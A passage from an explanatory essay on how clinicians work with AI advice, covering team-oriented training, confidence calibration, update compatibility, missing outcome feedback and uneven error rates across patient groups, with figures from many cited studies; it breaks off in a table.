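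Bansal and colleagues trained two kinds of model on six datasets, two of them artificial. The team's expected score rose in ten of the twelve comparisons. When the simpler model predicted which hospital patients would die, the expected score rose from 0.694 to 0.760, while the AI's own accuracy fell only from 88.1% to 87.7%.

These gains are less reliable than they look because the expected score depends on the AI's stated confidence. Raising its confidence in a correct answer from 80% to 95% lifts the expected score from 0.6 to 0.9, but the user accepts the same answer and earns the same point. Measured by points actually earned, the new training did worse in all eight comparisons on real data. In the hospital example, the score fell from 0.800 to 0.765. The experiments support the idea that the most accurate AI isn't necessarily the best teammate, but they don't yet give hospitals a better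 way to train an AI teammate.

The results also depended on the user's accuracy and the penalty for mistakes. With a user who was right 80% of the time, the expected gain on the hospital data was 0.127 instead of 0.066. There was no gain with a perfect user and a penalty of 5 points per mistake. On a credit-risk dataset, the team-trained AI had low confidence in every case, so the user decided them all. The team's expected score was still slightly higher than with an AI that was 73% accurate.

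No people took part in these experiments, and real users may not follow the AI's confidence so closely. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) assumes that people trust an AI less if it contradicts them when they feel sure. An AI that specialises in a clinician's weak spots may do worse on the cases the clinician finds easy, and so lose the clinician's trust on the hard ones. The paper's system switches between two models, one trained to agree with people where they are confident and the other to be right where they are not. In simulations based on real people's accuracy and confidence, it raised team accuracy by up to 9% over a standard AI trained for accuracy and 6% over one trained for team performance, although each of its two models was less accurate on its own than the standard AI. In a hospital, however, the model trained to agree would sometimes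 endorse a confident doctor's mistake, which would be hard to justify to the patient.

Disagreement takes time to resolve as well as reducing trust. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) points out that advice can improve an expert's decision only by contradicting it, and that experts then spend time resolving the conflict. The paper proposes training the AI to withhold advice when the likely benefit is too small.

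### Confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones

If AI B reported low confidence for every patient with an implant, the clinician would not need to work out the rule for when it fails. But this works only if its confidence is lower for wrong answers than for right ones. An AI that is right 66% of the time and reports 66% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help the clinician decide which answers to reject.

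*Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity improves AI-assisted Decision Making* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) tested how much this matters. It measured separation as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

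In one experiment, 110 people watched three-second animations of moving dots and said which of four colours was most common. After answering, they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own. Each person worked with one of five AIs for 100 animations.

| AI's accuracy | Separation | People before advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
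| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

Among the four equally accurate AIs, better separation raised the team's score by 11 points. With the best of them, people outperformed the AI by 12 points and their own first answers by 25. The fifth AI was no more accurate than its users, yet its team beat three of the four teams that had a more accurate AI.

People would have done even better, scoring about 84%, if they had accepted every right answer from the fourth AI and kept their usual accuracy on the rest. They learned the correct colour after each animation, which helped them judge how far to trust the AI's confidence. Clinicians often don't get this feedback, and the confidence of some AIs, such as GPT-5-mini in the study by Xu and colleagues, is less informative.

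### When an update breaks what users have learned

Even a clinician who has learned where an AI fails can lose that advantage when the developer improves the AI. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose readmission software is 95% accurate. Over a year, she learns to trust it for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients.

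Suppose the old version of the software was wrong about 50 of 1,000 patients, all of them younger people with diabetes. The doctor decided those cases alone and got 40 right, so the team got 990 right. The new version is wrong about only 20 patients, all elderly. The doctor, unaware of the change, accepts those 20 wrong answers. The doctor also keeps overriding the software for the 50 younger patients, although it is now right about them, and again gets 10 wrong. The team now gets 970 right, so its accuracy has fallen from 99% to 97% even though the software's has risen from 95% to 98%.

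An update is backward compatible if it introduces no new errors. Bansal and colleagues measure how close an update comes to this with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right.

In the example, the score is 930 ÷ 950, or 97.9%. So a team can get worse despite a high score if the new errors fall where users trust the software. If the 20 errors had been among the younger patients instead, the score would have been 100%. The team would have stayed at 990 at first, and could have reached 996 once the doctor learned which 20 patients still needed her attention.

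In the assembly-line game with Marvin, workers judged 150 objects, and halfway through, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For one group the update was compatible. If Marvin had failed on all blue squares, for example, it now failed only on small blue squares. For another group, Marvin also began to fail on objects it had got right.

The compatible update raised workers' scores. With the incompatible one, they scored lower than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they lost money while learning where the new version failed. Nobody played all 150 rounds with the old version, so the researchers estimated that score by extending earlier results, assuming that workers had nothing more to learn by round 75 (Bansal's 2021 thesis, *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making*). The game also ended 75 rounds after the update, and over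 a longer period the extra accuracy might have made up for the money lost.

Ordinary retraining can introduce many new errors. Bansal and colleagues trained a neural network and a simpler model to predict deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The simpler model's performance rose from 0.68 to 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing, but its compatibility score was only 40%, compared with 76% for the neural network. Few products already in use would receive such a large increase in data, so typical medical updates may be less disruptive.

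To make updates more compatible, the researchers added a penalty to the training:

total loss = *L* + *w* × *D*.

*L* is the ordinary loss, which measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the right answers. *D* is the same loss counted only on cases the old version got right, and *w* sets its weight. With *w* = 1, a mistake on one of those cases adds twice as much to the total loss as the same mistake elsewhere. At first, increasing *w* made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility eventually required giving up accuracy.

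Researchers call these new errors "negative flips", and *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) is one of several later attempts to reduce them. They also occur in language models. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six updates to openly available models and found no single signal that reliably predicted which correct answers would become wrong. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly answered the blue whale, but its successor, Qwen3, answered the howler monkey.

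### Updating medical AI

Many hospital systems rank patients by risk instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötleş, Denton and Wiens, 2023) measures compatibility for such systems as the share of correctly ordered patient pairs that stay correctly ordered after an update. Its training method raised this share by 0.019 for a model that predicts risk of death, without making the model worse at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

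A measure of this kind can still miss a serious change. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, added laboratory results to a model that flags the 20% of emergency patients most likely to need admission. The updated model flagged 38.4% of all patients who were later admitted, compared with 35.9% after retraining on the old data. But among admitted patients who had no laboratory results yet, it flagged only 4.2%, compared with 18.8%. The model had learned that doctors order fewer tests for patients who seem less ill, so it ranked untested patients lower. The same thing happened at a second hospital.

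Training for compatibility recovered only part of this loss, raising the figure to 11.3%. Setting separate alert thresholds for tested and untested patients brought it back to 18.7%, while the overall figure stayed at 38.1%. The study analysed past records, so it can't show whether staff would have noticed the change. But a nurse who relied on the list to spot seriously ill new arrivals would have had little reason to suspect the change.

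Frequent updates also leave clinicians less time to learn where the AI fails. A clinician who sees 500 cases between updates with an AI that is 95% accurate will encounter about 25 errors and may find out about only a few. Retraining staff after every release is rarely practical. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, point out that retraining takes up experts' time, that there may be too many changes to learn, and that developers often can't summarise the changes in a form people understand.

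Not telling clinicians about an update is also risky. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a model after an update had made it worse, and another study in which simply telling users about an update helped repair trust after failures. Before installing an update, hospital staff can also run both versions on past cases with known diagnoses and look at the cases that only the old version gets right. If many of these involve the same kind of patient, the hospital can warn clinicians or delay the update.

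### How much extra accuracy is enough

A large enough gain in accuracy outweighs all of this. If AI A were 99% accurate, a clinician who accepted its every answer would outperform AI B's team at its best. More generally, suppose the less accurate AI is right with probability *p*, and clinicians recognise a share *s* of its errors without raising false alarms. If they correct a share *k* of the errors they recognise, the team scores

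*p* + *s* × *k* × (1 − *p*).

A rival AI with unforeseeable errors is the better choice if its own accuracy is higher than this. For AI B the threshold is 98.2%, but it falls to 91% if clinicians recognise half of the errors and correct half of those. Real errors may be even harder to recognise. The two patterns that Stringham and colleagues thought worth teaching covered 36.7% of GPT-3.5-turbo's errors on health questions. If clinicians recognised that share of AI B's errors and corrected 85% of them, a rival would be the better choice above about 92% accuracy.

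Hospitals may also rarely have to choose between an accurate AI and one whose confidence is informative. Li and Steyvers compared 102 versions of language models on a reading test and found that the confidence of the more accurate ones usually separated right answers from wrong ones better, with a correlation of 0.84. In their theory, a less accurate AI has no advantage when the user is only guessing, because the user should then accept every answer.

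Improving an AI can also lower the team's accuracy through correlation neglect, the double counting of shared evidence, as Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) show in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. For someone who trusts the AI fully, this can happen if they already have more than half of its evidence. But the effect can be small. In their formula, a clinician who is right 85% of the time alone and already has 80% of the AI's evidence drops to 84.3% at worst, when the AI is about 69% accurate. Further improvements to the AI raise the team's accuracy again.

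Kong and colleagues also analysed data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with GPT-4o or a much weaker model. Help from the AI raised their accuracy by 21 points on average, even though they gave its information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. GPT-4o alone would still have outperformed the people using it.

Greater accuracy may also make people less attentive. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters reviewed 44 CVs. Some of the recruiters received AI recommendations, the quality of which was varied at random. Those with the better AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse one, who put in more effort and spent longer on each CV. If clinicians react in the same way, *k* falls as the AI improves. That hardly matters once the AI is accurate enough to accept outright, but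 an AI only slightly better than its predecessor could leave patients worse off.

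## Why users do not learn without feedback

To learn an AI's error boundary, a user has to see the AI's answer, find out the correct answer, compare the two before forgetting the case, and notice which feature the errors share. Clinicians rarely get as much help with this as workers did in the assembly-line game with Marvin, who only had to find the shared feature. Even then, one worker needed about 45 rounds to find it.

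### What clinicians find out about their patients

A radiologist who reads with AI software usually sees its answer beside the image, but finding out whether that answer is correct is harder. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* points out that a radiologist's report is an opinion, and that images carry no labels marking the important abnormalities. Sometimes a pathologist can settle the question with a biopsy, and breast radiologists interviewed for *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists* described checking their own reading against the result. But a biopsy only happens if somebody found the image suspicious, and by the time the result arrives, the radiologist has to remember or look up what the AI marked.

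Peer review can also cover unsuspicious cases. In the pilot scheme described in *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, radiologists received a colleague's score for each reviewed case and had to look at the images again if the score showed a discrepancy. But the colleague judges the same image, so if a tumour is hard to see, the radiologist, the colleague and the AI may all miss it, and the review will record an agreement.

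Emergency physicians rarely find out what happens to their patients, because the patients leave within hours. In *I never hear what happens, even if they die*, a survey of emergency physicians by Lavoie, Plint and colleagues (2009), 97.3% of respondents wanted more information about outcomes, and the same share thought it would make their diagnoses more accurate. Ambulance crews also get little feedback. In a German survey, *The urgent need for patients' diagnoses and outcome feedback*, 31.8% of respondents received no feedback on their work, and most of the others received it no more than once a month.

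Strauss, Morgan and colleagues (2022) surveyed 24 physicians in two American emergency departments for *A Patient Outcomes–Driven Feedback Platform for Emergency Medicine Clinicians*, and found that 20 looked up outcomes by hand in patients' records. One physician kept a list in a pocket but could only track a couple of patients per shift. If that physician picked two patients at random each shift and the AI was wrong about 6% of patients, as in the invented fracture example, the list would include one AI error about every eight shifts.

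Strauss and colleagues built a tool that lists which of a physician's patients died in hospital, moved to more intensive care or came back within 72 hours. In a test, 12 clinicians took a median of about one minute to find all three figures for the past month. They had earlier guessed too low for deaths and too high for moves to more intensive care. The tool solves much of the problem of finding out what happened to patients, although a record of a return visit doesn't give the diagnosis. To learn about an AI from the tool, a physician would also need to see the AI's original answer next to each outcome.

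General practitioners have one advantage because their patients often come back. But patients may return months later, after another doctor has changed the treatment, or not at all if they recover or go elsewhere. Feedback from specialists is also slow. In *How do general practitioners and specialists value their mutual communication?*, a 2009 survey, 73% of general practitioners received feedback on their actions at most once every six months. That figure is old and covers only one source of feedback, but a doctor who receives feedback twice a year will struggle to connect it with a particular piece of AI advice.

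Finding the shared feature is hard for all of these clinicians because it takes several known errors of the same kind. A clinician who hears about three AI errors in a year, each in a different kind of patient, cannot generalise from them. Clinicians may never learn of even one error in the kinds of patient they seldom see.

### Selective outcomes

The outcomes that clinicians do learn are a biased sample, because the AI's advice affects which patients get tested. In the invented fracture example, the software found 180 fractures, raised 40 false alarms and missed 20 fractures. Suppose no radiologist rereads the X-rays, the clinician always follows the software, and every flagged patient has a follow-up appointment that settles the diagnosis. The clinician then learns about all 40 false alarms, but only about the missed fractures of patients who return to the same clinic, perhaps 5 of the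 20.

| | Actual figure | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 40 | 40 |
| Missed fractures | 20 | 5 |
| Share of errors that are false alarms | 67% | 89% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 97% |

This clinician will learn to doubt the software's flags and trust its all-clears, even though a missed fracture usually does more harm than a false alarm. More experience doesn't correct this, because the apparent sensitivity would still be 97% after ten times as many patients. The distortion is larger where the software is weaker. If 4 of the 5 returning patients have fragile bones, the software seems to detect 24 of 28 fractures (86%) in that group, when it actually detects 60%.

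In British fracture clinics, a radiologist later reports on every X-ray, which removes most of this bias if the result reaches the clinician who made the decision. A patient with chest pain who goes home on an AI's advice may get no second check.

Treatment can also hide false alarms. An emergency clinician quoted in *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department* often treats patients "to cover in case it is pneumonia". If an AI wrongly suggests pneumonia in a patient with a viral infection, the patient takes antibiotics, recovers anyway, and the AI appears to have been right.

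Clinicians also introduce bias when they choose which patients to follow up. Strauss and colleagues cite research showing that they tend to pick cases they already thought difficult or risky. Cases in which the clinician and the AI confidently made the same error are therefore among the least likely to be followed up.

There is a hint of selective outcomes in breast screening. *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* compared 21 radiologists who routinely read mammograms. Those who received feedback had 1.37 times the odds of correctly clearing a healthy woman as those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.85). That is equivalent to clearing about 92.5% of healthy women instead of 90%. Their odds of detecting a cancer were no better (odds ratio 0.98, interval 0.43 to 2.27).

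We would expect this pattern if most feedback concerned women who had further tests and turned out to be healthy. But the second interval includes both a large benefit and a large harm, and radiologists who get feedback may differ in other ways from those who don't.

### Advisers that were always right or always wrong

Experiments can remove these complications by giving some people every answer and others none. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) did this with 420 American psychology students. The students first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then received advice on five of them. Some discussed each of the five for up to five minutes with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, which was told to argue for a particular answer whether or not it was true. Others saw only a one-line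 hint naming an answer.

On the first four questions, the adviser was either always right or always wrong. About half the students learned the correct answer after each one. For the fifth question, which was the test, Jones and colleagues chose one that the student had already answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students gave in.

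| Advice | Correct answers shown | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, students followed the adviser that had been right before far more often than the one that had been wrong. Without feedback, they couldn't tell the two apart. They followed the one that had been wrong slightly more often, but that difference could easily be chance. The hints are closer to most medical software, which marks an image without giving an argument. The pattern with hints was the same, at lower levels.

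Feedback also led some students to overrely on the adviser. The adviser was wrong on the fifth question, so everyone who followed it was overrelying. Among students who had talked to the previously right adviser, 67% of those with feedback gave up a correct answer, compared with 38% of those without. The students with feedback had learned from four confirmed successes that the adviser was good, but not which questions it would get wrong. A clinician who has seen an AI succeed many times but never fail is in the same position, because feedback can show where an AI fails only if it includes some errors.

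Students without feedback did notice some of the false claims. When the adviser disagreed with them during the first four conversations, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But its false claims didn't make them trust it less later. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. A doctor who overrules the software about one patient and never hears the outcome may react the same way.

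Feedback did not always stop people from relying on a poor adviser when they were unsure of their own answer. In an earlier experiment, 123 students all received feedback. The fifth question was one they had answered with little confidence, and the adviser was right about it half the time. Even after the adviser had been wrong four times in a row, 61% of them followed it, though they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. In a matching experiment without feedback, 89% followed the adviser that had been wrong every time, and 90% followed the one that had been right every time.

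These results come from five short conversations in one sitting, with no payment for correct answers and nothing at stake for a patient. The feedback was also unusually good because it was immediate and always correct. No medical software is wrong every time, and an adviser that is always wrong is much easier to detect than one that is right 94% of the time and fails in one kind of patient. The experiment is therefore evidence about learning how good an adviser is overall, and learning where it fails should be harder.

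### Advice of unknown quality

Jones's students had only four questions on which to judge their adviser. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) gave people many more. The DGP, or data-generating process, is here whatever produces the AI's advice. In the experiment, 377 Americans looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the chance that each person was over 21. They then saw an AI's verdict, "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate before the next photograph.

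The AI was right 76.3% of the time. Participants were right 61.8% of the time before seeing its advice and 66.2% after, counting an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 50%. Even with the advice, 91% of participants were less accurate than the AI. Their accuracy did not change reliably over the 160 rounds, either before or after advice.

Half the participants also received information about the AI's accuracy, overall and for each age group, but this made little difference to their estimates. At the end, they put its accuracy at 68% on average, compared with 67% among participants without this information, and the two groups revised their estimates in much the same way.

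The AI's advice changed participants' estimates most when they were already confident. Participants who were almost sure that someone was under 21 gave an average chance of 2.5% that the person was older. If the AI disagreed, they raised this to 31.8%, a large increase but not enough to change the typical answer. Participants who had put the chance between 40% and 50% raised it by only about 8 percentage points.

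The AI classified about 83% of the people over 21 and 30% of those under 21 as "Over 21", so that result was 2.8 times as likely for someone over 21. If that evidence were entirely new, a participant who had put the chance that the person was over 21 at 45% should have raised it to about 69%, and one who had put it at 2.5% should have raised it to less than 7%. The ideal changes would be smaller because the AI and the participant used the same photograph. The large changes may still have been sensible, since people who say they are almost certain about a stranger's age are often overconfident.

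No group saw the true ages during the experiment, so it can't show how much feedback would have helped. Without feedback, people did not learn to make better use of the AI, even after 160 rounds.

### A sudden fall in quality

A clinician who has learned how far to trust an AI also has to notice when the AI changes. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed data from an experiment in which 100 people chose chess moves, saw an AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. For one group, the quality of the AI's advice fell from 80% to 20% after 20 of the 30 trials.

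In the ten trials before the change, 69.6% of this group's final moves were good. In the next five, only 20.8% were, about what they would have scored by copying the AI every time. In the last five, 32.8% were. Their first choices, made before they saw the advice, showed no comparable drop, so harder positions can't explain the fall. Of the 48 people who had started with a reasonable score, only four got back to 90% of their earlier level. Ten trials is a short time to adapt, and more might have recovered later. But a fall in the AI's accuracy from 80% to 20% is unusually easy to notice. If an update to medical software lowered its accuracy from 94% to 90%, clinicians would find the change harder to detect, because it would add only four errors per 100 patients.

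Liu also examined cases where an otherwise useful AI was wrong. In one dataset, 223 professionals with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology judged 24 cases, and the AI gave misleading advice on five. The professionals' accuracy on those five cases fell from 51.0% before the advice to 43.9% after it. In a similar experiment, 244 people without special expertise judged works of art, and their accuracy on the misleading cases fell from 51.2% to 34.0%.

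The dermatology professionals seem to have been better at resisting bad advice, but they also resisted good advice. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer only about 10% of the time, compared with about 31% in the art experiment. Someone who examined only the cases where the AI failed would have mistaken this underreliance for good judgment.

### Feedback across 74 studies

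If feedback matters this much, teams should do better in studies that provide it. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, checked this in the 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Only ten included conditions with outcome feedback. In the typical study, participants had one session with about 30 cases, with no practice and without seeing the correct answers, so they had little chance to learn about the AI.

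Berger and colleagues compared the team with whichever member did better alone, using the same measure, *g*, as the original analysis. The intervals are 95% credible intervals, which contain the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right.

| Conditions | Effects | *g* | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
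| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

When the AI explained its advice but participants never learned the answers, teams did clearly worse than their better member. With both explanations and feedback, the estimated gain over the better member was positive, but its interval includes zero, so we can't conclude that these teams achieved complementary performance. There is stronger evidence of a difference between explanations with and without feedback, estimated at 0.60, though its interval (0 to 0.94) just reaches zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

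Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can check them against the truth. Users cannot judge whether the AI is right by how convincing its explanation sounds until they have seen convincing explanations turn out to be wrong.

This evidence is correlational, because none of the 74 studies compared otherwise identical groups with and without feedback. Researchers who reveal the answers may also choose different tasks, recruit more motivated people or use a weaker AI. A weaker AI could matter because the earlier analysis found that teams beat both members more easily when the human is the stronger one. Berger and colleagues added each of the original study's explanatory factors to their model in turn, and the direction of the result never changed. Any one of those factors is therefore an unlikely explanation, but unrecorded differences could still be responsible.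 The most encouraging estimate also rests on only 24 effects.

The analysis could also understate the benefit. Most studies reported average performance over the whole session, which combines later cases with early ones, when people had little chance to have learned anything. Berger and colleagues found three studies with usable data on individual cases. In these, people agreed more with a better-performing AI over time only if the task gave them informative signals.

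### Whether the experiments gave people a fair chance

Researchers have often concluded that people use AI badly from experiments that didn't give participants enough information to use it well, according to Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*. They argue that researchers can call a decision biased only if a perfectly rational person with the same information as the participants could have worked out the best choice. Of 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 included conclusions about people's shortcomings, but only 10 of these met the standard in at least one condition.

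They illustrate the problem with an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights. An AI predicts whether each flight will be late, and participants know that it is right 80% of the time. They also see a number labeled only as the AI's confidence, but nobody tells them how often flights are late or whether their earlier decisions were right. The study's imaginary researchers find that people given explanations follow wrong advice more often and conclude that explanations cause overreliance.

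Suppose the AI correctly classifies 80% of late flights and 80% of on-time flights. If half of all flights are late, its predictions of delay are right 80% of the time. If only one in ten is late, they are right 31% of the time. Even a rational participant who doesn't know how often flights are late can't tell whether to believe a prediction of delay, and the vague confidence figure doesn't provide enough information to decide. Different participants will guess differently, and the study will record some of those guesses as bias.

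The objection also affects what overreliance means. If an AI is right 80% of the time, and a user can neither outperform it nor tell which of its answers are wrong, the user does best to accept them all. That user will still count as overreliant in the 20% of cases where the AI is wrong.

In the first four conversations of Jones's study, both kinds of adviser agreed with the student twice and disagreed twice, and the student had been confident about all four questions. Without the correct answers, students saw identical records of agreement and could tell the advisers apart only by the quality of their arguments. Their failure to do so is therefore weak evidence of a flaw in their reasoning, but good evidence that people in that situation will keep following a bad adviser. Kovach and colleagues accept a similar limit, since there is no single correct way to respond to advice of unknown reliability.

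Feedback alone may not satisfy Hullman and colleagues, who point out that a person learns very little from each case. Suppose a clinician wants to know whether an AI is right 90% or 80% of the time for a certain kind of patient, and at first thinks both equally likely. If the clinician then learns the outcomes of 20 such patients and the AI was wrong about 4 of them, 80% is still only about 2.4 times as likely as 90%.

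Lack of information does not explain every failure. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues knew the AI's performance figures and still misused its advice. In many of the other experiments, better-informed participants would probably have done better, so the average results likely underestimate what people could achieve with an AI. Those averages may reflect clinical practice more closely, because clinicians also often don't know how many of the patients the AI flags have the condition, or how many of those it cleared were ill.

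## When the AI's errors fall on particular patient groups

Errors that occur mostly in one group of patients should be easier to anticipate than scattered ones, as they were with AI B, the imaginary software that failed only on patients with metal implants. But with real software, error rates differ less between groups, the groups are often rarer, and clinicians may be unable to see the feature that defines them.

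### How reliability comes to differ between groups

An AI trained on past patients learns least about the kinds of patient that are rare in its data. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that chest X-ray models did best on the age and sex groups with the most scans, and substantially worse on patients under 40 or over 65. Ordinary training contributes because it counts every patient equally. If a group makes up 5% of the patients, one extra point of accuracy among the other 95% offsets a 19-point loss in that group.

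Adding patients from the group often helps, but some groups are also harder to diagnose. Dowie (2025), in *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, reviews a study that used 150 images each of lighter and darker skin. Even with equal numbers, accuracy for melanoma was 60% on lighter skin and 53% on darker skin. That is a small difference on so few images, but it may be real, because lesions stand out less against dark skin and software has more trouble finding their edges.

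Biased labels can make an AI miss more disease in one patient group, and tests that use the same labels will not reveal it. *Inequity in imaging* (Parkar, Offiah and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which 42% of women and 58% of men with the same symptoms received a diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease that makes breathing difficult. Suppose 100 women and 100 men all have COPD, and doctors diagnose them at those rates. An AI that reproduced the recorded diagnoses perfectly would miss 58 of the women and 42 of the men. If researchers also used those records as the reference standard, the AI would score 100% for both sexes.

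Researchers can look for bad labels by checking how often experts disagree about them. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) found that radiologists disagreed about chest X-rays at low and broadly similar rates across patient groups, and concluded that label errors were probably not a major cause of its model's uneven performance. The similar rates are good evidence that the labels were not much noisier for one group than another, but weaker evidence against bias, because radiologists who all underdiagnosed women would agree with one another.

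An AI can also take a shortcut, using a feature that accompanies the disease in the training data but isn't a sign of it. Older people tend to have less dense bones, and bone density affects how a chest X-ray looks. If most of the older patients in the training data had pneumonia, the AI could diagnose many of them correctly by inferring their age from their bone density. It would then report pneumonia in older patients who actually had heart failure. Computer scientist Jenna Wiens gives a similar example in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. If doctors had underdiagnosed heart failure in women, a model trained on their records could come to associate being female with low risk.

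Clinicians may be unable to notice a shortcut. Standard models could identify which public collection an X-ray came from with near-perfect accuracy, probably because hospitals use different scanners and procedures. According to *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* (2026), neural networks can also identify a patient's self-reported race from a medical image, although human experts cannot and nobody has explained how the networks do it.

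### Gaps in three specialties

Researchers have measured gaps ranging from slight to very large. *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling* (2025) tested a model that predicts pancreatic cancer from patients' past diagnoses and medicines. For predictions up to 12 months ahead, it scored 0.901 for White patients and 0.870 for Black patients, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The 95% confidence intervals (0.897 to 0.904 and 0.860 to 0.880) do not overlap. The study attributes the gap to the larger number of White patients in the data. That is plausible, but men also outnumbered women, and the model scored no better for men (0.892) than for women (0.900).

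A much larger gap appeared in dermatology. Dowie describes a 2025 study by Patel Housley and colleagues, who tested GPT-4o on 324 skin images whose diagnoses had been confirmed by biopsy. Its accuracy for melanoma was 71% on the lightest skin types (95% confidence interval 62% to 78%) and 42% on the darkest (30% to 54%). Its sensitivity was 100% on the lightest skin (57% to 100%) and 43% on the darkest (16% to 75%), but these intervals are so wide that each group can have included only a handful of melanomas. The model was not given the patient's history or the lesion's location on the body.

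In radiology, the apparent gap in a model's accuracy between patient groups depends on how researchers divide the patients. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to recognise an enlarged heart, using a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays, and tested it on about a tenth of them. Its accuracy differed little by sex (88% for men, 87% for women) but more by age (91% for patients up to 60, 84% for older ones) and weight (87% for patients of normal weight, 81% for the most obese). Across all the recorded groups, it ranged from 80% to 94%.

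The researchers then used an algorithm to sort the images into groups, based on the model's predictions and the patterns that a separate, non-medical AI had extracted from the images. The model's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the 15 groups. In the worst group, the model reported an enlarged heart in almost every patient, including 98% of those without one.

Those patients mainly shared a high score from the model. The algorithm had partly sorted patients by the AI's answer, so the comparison with age or sex isn't quite fair. But clinicians can see the AI's answer, so it would help them to know that some kinds of positive result are much less reliable than others.

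Gaps in accuracy between patient groups can also change with how a user phrases a question. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (2026) tested three language models on 286 radiology cases, each in eight versions that differed in the patient's race and sex. Basic instructions produced ten significant differences between groups. Having the models answer several times and taking the most common answer produced four, and asking them to reason step by step produced none. With this many comparisons, some of the differences may be due to chance. Still, two doctors using the same model could face different error boundaries because they word their questions differently.

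### Whether clinicians are better where the AI is worse

When an AI is less accurate for some patients, a clinician can improve on it there only by being more accurate than the AI, which is not always the case. *Bias-constrained multimodal intelligence for equitable and reliable clinical AI* (2026) compared an AI called BiasCareVL with three human experts on chest X-rays. Both the AI and the experts did worse on older patients. The AI's accuracy varied by 5.7 points between age groups, while the experts' varied by 11.8, 12.6 and 14.4 points. The AI outperformed the experts in every age group, especially among patients aged 80 and over. A clinician who took over the oldest patients because the AI was weakest there would have made the results worse.

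BiasCareVL may be unusually even, because its developers designed it to limit bias. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined a model that was about as accurate as radiologists overall. The study's 2024 preprint reports that, on 666 chest X-rays, the share of sick patients the model missed varied more between groups than the share board-certified radiologists missed, for all three conditions tested. If the model and the radiologists are equally accurate overall and the model's accuracy varies more, the radiologists probably do better than the model for some patients.

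Where a patient lives can matter as well. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (2026) compared AI with practitioners in real clinical settings. In the country or city where developers had built the model, the AI was right 82.9% of the time and practitioners 77.3%. Elsewhere, the AI was right 74.1% of the time and practitioners 76.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. A hospital that buys software from abroad may therefore have more to gain from its clinicians' judgment than the developer's tests suggest. This is one of the few group differences that clinicians can't miss, because it applies to all their patients at once.

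### Why a small group is hard to notice

Suppose an AI advises on 1,000 patients, of whom 5% belong to a particular group. It is wrong for 20% of that group and 5% of everyone else. The clinician learns the correct diagnosis for one patient in ten.

| | In the group | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
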